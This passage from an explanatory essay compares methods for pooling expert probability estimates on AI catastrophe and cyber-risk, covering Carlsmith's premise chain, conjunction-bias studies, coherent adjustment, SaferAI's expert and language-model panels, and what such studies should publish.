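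The forecasters also answered a more direct question about a longer period. Their median estimate was a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 through losing control of AGI. Their median estimate for AGI by 2070 was 40%, so the two medians together imply a risk of about 2.4%, nearly 12 times the product of the premises. The later deadline could explain some of the gap, but the two figures are consistent only if more than nine-tenths of the risk comes after 2070 or by a route outside the six premises.

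An added question in Good Judgment's survey warned forecasters that people might fail to condition on earlier premises or might avoid suitably extreme probabilities. It then asked whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the figure they would have given directly, and in which direction. It asked only about worlds where all six premises hold, so routes that bypass a premise shouldn't affect the answer. However, forecasters answered it at the end of the survey, after working through the chain and being told which errors to suspect, so their answers aren't direct estimates in the way that figures given at the start would be.

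### Experiments on judging the whole and judging the parts

Nobody can yet score these forecasts against the outcome, so evidence on whether people are more accurate when they estimate the conclusion directly or when they estimate each premise has to come from other fields. In psychology experiments that use events with known probabilities, people's direct estimates of a conjunction tend to be too high.

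Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, let people choose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. The single draw wins 50% of the time and the seven draws win 48% of the time, but most people preferred the seven draws. The usual explanation is that they start from the 90% and lower their estimate too little.

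People made the opposite mistake when an event could happen in several ways. They preferred a single draw with a 50% chance of winning to a 52% chance of drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles. So the experiment suggests that a direct estimate will be too high for a catastrophe that needs many likely steps, and too low for one that can come by many unlikely routes. It doesn't show how large the error will be, because a preference for 48% over 50% shows only that people ranked the two probabilities wrongly.

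Professional forecasters make a related error when the combined events form a story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the probability of events in the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would follow. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though its event was a special case of the first group's. Someone who judges an account of AI takeover as a whole, from incentives to deployment to disaster, could overestimate its probability in the same way.

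Breaking an estimate into parts doesn't always make it more accurate, however. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied quantities that people estimate by multiplying parts. When they reanalysed earlier studies, decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and very uncertain, but not on six where it wasn't. They found the same pattern in experiments with 280 people, ten problems and 1,078 estimates. On the more ordinary problems, decomposition often made the answers worse.

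The risk of AI catastrophe is uncertain, which seems to favour decomposition, but it isn't extreme in the same way as the answers to MacGregor and Armstrong's problems. Those answers were very large numbers, which people find hard to picture but can build up from familiar parts. A probability of 5% isn't hard to picture in that way. The parts of Carlsmith's argument are also hardly more familiar than the whole, and few people have better intuitions about premise 5, for example, than about catastrophe.

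*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) shows mathematically what the parts must be like for decomposition to improve an estimate. It treats each answer as a person's underlying opinion plus random error. In the decomposition it studies, a person estimates an event's probability under several background scenarios and averages the results, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Averaging can cancel errors, but multiplying a chain of probabilities, as in Carlsmith's argument, tends to accumulate them, so the case for decomposing is harder to make there.

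Suppose a person estimates the probabilities of six premises, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.35 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.1. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, because the person is in a gloomy or cheerful mood, the factor is about 4. A direct estimate that is usually within a factor of two would be more accurate than the product in both cases, if it had no systematic bias.

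In a large group, premise-based pooling gains most from decomposition because it averages out random errors in the estimates for each premise before multiplying. Averaging each person's product of the premises does nearly as well, unless mood makes a person's errors correlated across premises. Averaging direct estimates also removes random error and requires no multiplication.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. If every member of a panel puts each of six premises at 85% when the true figure is 95%, the product will be 38% instead of 74%, however large the panel is. If they all find the story as a whole too convincing, their average direct estimate will be too high. A panel could look for these errors by randomly assigning half its members to give only an overall estimate and the other half to give only estimates for the premises. If the questions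 were about short chains whose outcomes will soon be known, like those that could separate mood from worldview, the results would also show which half was closer to the truth.

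## Methods that use premises and conclusions together

A panel that has estimates for both the premises and the conclusion can use both. It can adjust all the estimates until they are consistent, or ask its members how strongly the premises depend on one another. It can also work through the whole argument once for each member and pool the results, as SaferAI does in its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

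### Coherent adjustment

In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi (2006) proposed a method that starts with every probability the members are willing to give, for single events and for combinations of events. The group then makes these numbers coherent while changing them as little as possible, as measured by the sum of squared changes. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls the idea behind this method "minimal mutilation".

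Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with three judges and two premises in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. The last row of the table below shows the adjusted figures.

| | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | 10% |
| Bob | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Chris | 95% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 76.7% | 10% | 26.7% |
| Adjusted | 76.7% | 18.3% | 18.3% |

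Chris thinks the second premise is impossible, yet gives 60% to both premises together. This makes the averages incoherent too, because the average for both premises (26.7%) is higher than the average for the second alone (10%). The smallest change that fixes this, measured by squared distance, is to set both figures to 18.3%, halfway between them. Moving each figure by 8.3 points gives half the total squared distance of moving one by 16.7 points. The 76.7% doesn't conflict with anything, so it stays the same.

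The group could instead correct Chris's estimates first, which changes the 0% and 60% to 30% each, and then average. That gives 20% for the second premise and 16.7% for both premises together. The order doesn't always matter. In the opening example of *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, two epidemiologists judge whether the next flu pandemic will come in 2019. Amira gives 50% to yes and 10% to no, and Benito gives 20% and 60%. Correcting each person's estimates by squared distance and then averaging gives 50% for yes, and so does averaging first and then correcting.

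People can also leave questions blank. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that linear averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question. When answers are missing, the averages can conflict even if nobody has made a mistake, because each average comes from a different group of people.

Suppose six specialists each assign an unconditional probability of 90% to a different premise, and a seventh person estimates only the conclusion, at 5%. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 60%, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 40%, which is 35 points above the seventh person's estimate. Coherent adjustment spreads this gap evenly over all seven figures, lowering each premise to 85% and raising the conclusion to 10%. Without the seventh person's estimate, the method would give no single figure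 for the conclusion, because anything from 40% to 90% is consistent with the premises.

### Does the adjustment make forecasts more accurate?

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five sets of forecasts with known outcomes. The forecasters were business students judging share prices, students judging economic indicators, basketball fans judging two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners judging local house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 two-part combinations, such as "A and B" or "A or not B".

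The table shows Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Subject | People | Original answers | Each person made coherent | Plain averages | Coherent adjustment of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
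| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The adjusted figures score better in every row, and would have done so however the events turned out. The true list of ones and zeros is always coherent. The coherent lists form a convex set (a shape without dents), so moving an incoherent list to the nearest coherent one brings it closer to every point in the set, including the truth. This improves the Brier score, which is the squared distance from the truth. The same holds for the comparison with plain averages, because the group adjustment is the coherent list nearest to those averages.

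The experiment measured the size of the gain. Averaging alone improved the score by a mean of 0.042 across the five groups, and making the averages coherent improved it by another 0.016. Half of that second gain came from the share-price group. In the other four groups it averaged about 0.01, which is useful but wouldn't make up for a panel's bad information.

Predd and colleagues also used a measure with no such guarantee, called slope, which is the average probability people gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that didn't. On this measure, the group adjustment beat the original answers in four sets and tied in the fifth. But in four of the five sets it did worse than making each person's own answers coherent and leaving the disagreements between people alone. These results support pooling less strongly, but they still support removing incoherence.

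The method needs an extra step for an argument like Carlsmith's, because it works on the probabilities of events and his premises are conditional. The panel first has to turn each person's answers into running products. Kokotajlo's fall from 77% after the first premise to 43.5% after the sixth, and his direct estimate is 65%. If we treat the six products and the direct estimate as seven separate reports, the conclusion has a probability of 49.9% in the nearest coherent set.

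This compromise treats Kokotajlo as certain of premises 5 and 6, which he put at 95% and 98%, because it sets the probability at 49.9% after the fourth, fifth and sixth steps. The method requires only that the running product never rise. It doesn't account for the fact that the product should fall at every step for someone who doubts every premise, or that his last running product is calculated while his 65% is an opinion.

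Some later versions give people different weights. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* is meant for large groups in which some forecasters are more credible than others, and *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* extends earlier work that weights people by how coherent their answers are. Weighting by coherence seems risky for chains of premises, because anyone who calculates their estimate of the conclusion from their premise estimates will look perfectly coherent. The weights could then reward people whose direct estimates contain no new information.

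### Why coherence can't settle independence

The adjustment changes nothing for Ann and Ben, because both gave coherent answers. Predd and colleagues note that when coherent people all answer the same questions, the method returns the plain averages, which here are 50%, 50% and 34%. On a panel like this, coherent adjustment therefore gives the same result as conclusion-based pooling.

The group therefore can't use it to determine whether the premises are independent. With both premises at 50%, a conclusion of 34% is as coherent as one of 25%.

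The group could also assume that the premises are independent, which requires the conclusion's probability to equal the product of the premises' probabilities. The nearest figures that obey this rule are 53% for each premise and 28% for the conclusion. However, the guarantee of accuracy no longer holds, because the lists of probabilities that satisfy the rule form a curved surface. If both premises turn out true, the new figures have a worse Brier score than the averages they replaced. The 28% figure is also not evidence of whether it was sensible to assume independence.

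### Pooling a measure of dependence

Dietrich and List suggest asking group members directly how strongly the premises depend on one another. The group pools these answers, pools its members' probabilities for each premise, and calculates the conclusion's probability from both.

In the version where Ann thinks the premises are dependent, she gives each 20% but both together 10%. Ben still thinks they are independent and gives both together 64%. The average for each premise is still 50%. The group now needs a number for how dependent the premises are, and several are available.

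| Measure of dependence | Ann | Ben | Pooled | Both premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the product | 6 points | 0 | 3 points | 28% |
| Correlation | 0.375 | 0 | 0.19 | 30% |
| Odds ratio | 7 | 1 | 2.6 | 31% |
| Ratio to the product | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 44% |

The odds ratio is the odds of the second premise if the first is true, divided by its odds if the first is false. In the table, it is pooled by the geometric mean and the others by plain averages. All four describe the same two people, but the results range from 28% to 44%.

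Some of these measures can also produce impossible probabilities. If each premise had averaged 70%, a ratio of 1.75 would put the probability of both at 86%, which is higher than the probability of either alone. The correlation can fail in a similar way when one premise is very likely and the other very unlikely. The odds ratio gives a coherent answer for any premise probabilities, so it is probably the safest choice for a group that wants to try this approach.

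The excess over the product is less safe but shows most clearly what the method leaves out. For any group that uses linear pooling,

average probability of both = product of the premise averages + average excess + covariance across people.

For Ann and Ben, this is 25% + 3% + 9% = 37%, which is the average of 10% and 64%. Premise-based pooling uses only the first term, pooling a measure of dependence adds the second, and conclusion-based pooling includes all three. The 3 points come from Ann's belief that the premises are dependent. The 9 points come from Ben giving the higher estimate on both premises, which neither of them reported and both may not know.

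If both members say the premises are independent, this method gives 25%, as premise-based pooling does. That is right if the premises are like tosses of two separate coins, but not if they are like two tosses of the same bent coin. A group that thinks its premises fall in between could add part of the third term. If it thought a third of the covariance reflected real insight, it would report 31%. No questionnaire supplies that fraction, but if the group writes it down, critics can at least challenge it.

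The method is hard to use with six premises, because there are 64 combinations of true and false, and fixing the six premise probabilities still leaves 57 more numbers to specify. A panel that asks conditional questions avoids most of this work and then has to deal only with the disagreement between people.

### Running the model once per expert

Many risk models multiply quantities other than probabilities, such as the number of attacks and the cost of each. Analysts usually run these models as a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. When several experts provide estimates, the analyst has to decide which distributions to draw from.

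Suppose two experts assess a kind of cyberattack.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100 | 400 | 250 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $360 million | $185 million |

To keep each expert's answers together, the simulation picks A or B at random in every run and multiplies that person's three inputs. About half the results are $10 million and the rest are $360 million, with a mean of $185 million.

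To pool each input first, the simulation picks an expert separately for the number of attacks, the chance of success, and the damage. There are now eight possible results, from $10 million to $360 million, with a mean of $100 million. Bates used the same mixing to build synthetic estimates. An analyst could instead average each input once and multiply 250 attacks by a 20% chance of success by $2 million in damage, which also gives $100 million but with no spread.

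The choice matters even more when the question is whether damage exceeds a limit. Suppose a regulator wants to know the chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $200 million. The chance is 50% if each expert's answers stay together, 12.5% if the simulation mixes them, and zero if the analyst averages the inputs first. This difference matters in practice because *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers and governments use probabilistic thresholds of this general kind.

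Experts normally give a range for each input as well as a best guess. Each run then picks an expert at random and draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges. Using the same expert for every input can still give the wrong result if the inputs are related but drawn separately. Suppose A's 10% and $1 million are averages over two equally likely possibilities. If attackers learn quickly, the figures are 15% and $1.5 million, and if they don't, they are 5% and $0.5 million. Drawing the two inputs together gives an expected cost of $125,000 per attack, while drawing them separately gives $100,000.

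### What SaferAI's models do

SaferAI published its general method and its cyber-misuse study in December 2025. The study models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, but used a human panel for only one, ransomware attacks on small companies by a capable criminal group. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part.

The panel followed a modified Delphi process, in which people answer alone, discuss their reasons, and then answer again alone. Murray and colleagues asked for estimates of the ransomware model's ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, using tasks from two hacking tests to mark the levels. For example, an expert might have to estimate how likely a step is to succeed if a given task were the hardest that the criminals' AI could solve. Each round required 50 estimates per person, each with a best guess, a lowest and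 highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lies within that range. Between the rounds, superforecasters led an online discussion.

The simulation then takes every factor in a run from one of the nine experts, so it pools their conclusions. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that when a model has many small parts, each expert may imagine a different mechanism behind them, and the combined parts may not describe any coherent scenario. They are discussing how finely to divide a model, but the warning applies equally to mixing different experts' answers, so it is a good reason to keep each expert's answers together.

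The methodology doesn't keep each expert's uncertainty together in the same way, because it draws each factor from its own distribution and relies on shared causes in the model to connect the factors. AI ability is one such cause, but the main results hold it fixed, so it can't link the factors within a run. The researchers mention copulas, which are formulas that control how events move together without changing each event's probability, but decided against them for simplicity. They also say that the model ignores the likely link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it. If more criminals attempt the attacks that are more likely to succeed, this omission would make the expected damage too low.

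The conditional questions are also simplified. Experts judge each step of an attack assuming that the previous step succeeded, with no mention of earlier steps. This causes no error if attackers can reach a step only by passing all the earlier ones. But according to the paper, its steps needn't follow the order of the attack, in which case success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the others. If half of all attackers have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step and the rest have a 10% chance, the true chance of passing three steps is 36.5%, but conditioning only on the previous step gives 33.6%.

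The human panel's results are heavily skewed. Their mean lies above the middle half of the simulated results, so more than three-quarters of the runs fall below it. A few very high answers must account for much of the mean, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's did among Carlsmith's reviewers. Each of the nine people supplies a ninth of the runs, so it would be easy to list each person's average and let readers see whether one person accounts for most of the risk.

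### Dependence that no expert reports

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It finds that most current models assume that their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it.

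Running a model once per expert doesn't fix this. It preserves the pattern of some experts giving high answers to several questions, but it doesn't add a link between malware and evasion that all the experts left out. If the experts agree on every input, there is no such pattern to preserve.

Jackson and colleagues do not recommend modelling every link between inputs either. The number of pairs grows quickly as inputs are added, and the estimates of dependence may be so uncertain that they make the result worse. They see this as a reason to keep models small. For a panel on AI risk, modelling one or two shared causes, such as how suddenly AI improves, is probably more useful than including a long list of correlations that nobody knows how to estimate.

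Workshop participants also discussed who should supply the estimates. Few people understand both a field such as biosecurity and the current state of AI. Superforecasters are easier to find, but the participants doubted that their skill would carry over to very technical questions. This shortage makes expert-by-expert simulation difficult, because every expert has to answer every question. A specialist who could answer three of ten questions very well would have to guess at the other seven or not take part. The work can also be slow, and SaferAI's process can take a month of part-time work for a single model.

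One of the workshop's more widely shared conclusions was that the field should keep several different models and compare or average their results. If the models divide the path to harm into different steps, they have no common premises to pool, so only their conclusions can be averaged. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may disagree about the amount of damage but still rank the possible safeguards in the same order, which is enough for many decisions.

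### Panels of language models

For the eight attack models that had no human panel, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of experts. The model answered as five invented people, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The methodology paper describes taking the plain average of the five estimates for each factor. If a simulation starts from those averages, it pools the inputs first, unlike the simulation for the human panel. The cyber study, however, gives the rule of sampling one expert at a time without limiting it to humans. Comparing the two kinds of panel requires knowing which procedure produced each result.

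On the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. Pooling at different levels could contribute to such a gap, but the panels' answers explain much of it. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37.

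The level of pooling matters less when the simulated experts barely disagree. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reran the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now well behind the best models. Different simulated experts played by the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round and 0.5 points apart after discussion. When the two models played the same expert, their answers were 4.8 points apart, and discussion hardly reduced the gap. A panel of five experts played by one model is therefore closer to one expert than to five. Premise-based and conclusion-based pooling would give nearly the same result for such a panel, but only because its estimates differ so little.

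Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, pooled forecasts from 70 combinations of models and prompts. Well-chosen pairs of weaker forecasters often beat the strongest single one, but adding more models didn't consistently help. The paper also cites work showing that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, meaning that different models give similar answers to the same question.

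The panels made a mistake that Carlsmith's respondents also made. According to the ransomware study's briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the second figure. In each of Lorenz and Fritz's two panels, four of the five simulated experts started from the product, $165,000, which already allows for the victims who don't pay. A risk model that then multiplied by 30% would count the chance of non-payment twice and arrive at $49,500. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran the panel again. GPT-5.1's answers then stayed within 6% of the human median.

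Because simulated panels are easy to repeat, researchers can have a simulated expert answer all the questions in one conversation or start a new conversation for each. Lorenz and Fritz describe this as a trade between consistency and independence from earlier answers. Comparing the two is also close to the test that could separate mood from worldview in people. If high answers go together only within a single conversation, something is carrying over from one answer to the next. If they go together across separate conversations, the cause must lie in the model or the character it is playing. The result would not necessarily apply to human experts, but a group could use it to decide how to pool that panel's estimates.

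Peng and colleagues used forecasts from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about real events. It includes combined questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities, and Peng and colleagues pool the answers to these directly. Where the same models also forecast each event separately, researchers could pool the forecasts for each event, multiply the two results, and see whether this figure or the directly pooled one was closer to the truth. Pairs of events are much simpler than a six-step argument, but there are a great many of them and their outcomes are known.

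### What a study should publish

Readers can compute both results if a study publishes every person's answer to every question, with a label, which can be anonymous, showing which answers came from the same person. A separate list of answers for each question isn't enough, because it shows how widely people disagree but not whether the same people give high answers each time. Lorenz and Fritz found few studies they could reproduce, because researchers rarely release individual estimates.

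A study that can't publish individual answers for privacy reasons can instead report the average answer to each premise and the average of respondents' running products after each step. For linear pooling, these averages are enough to calculate the premise-based figure, the conclusion-based figure, and the pooled conditional probability of each step. Pooling by median or geometric mean still requires the individual answers.

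The summary should also record exactly what each person assumed when answering each question, and whether they gave an overall estimate before or after seeing the product. Blanks should stay blank, because readers can't tell a 50% that means "I don't know" from a considered 50%. If the panel held a discussion, readers also need the first-round answers, because discussion can bring estimates closer together without making them more accurate. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that, for their panels, disagreement in the first round was a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement in the last.

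For a simulation, the most useful addition is to report the average result for each expert alongside the result of mixing the experts' inputs. Both require only changing the sampling rule and running the same program again. SaferAI could also ask each expert to estimate the total yearly damage before the detailed questions begin. This would show whether the experts believe the total that the model calculates from their detailed answers, and it would supply the direct estimates that coherent adjustment needs.
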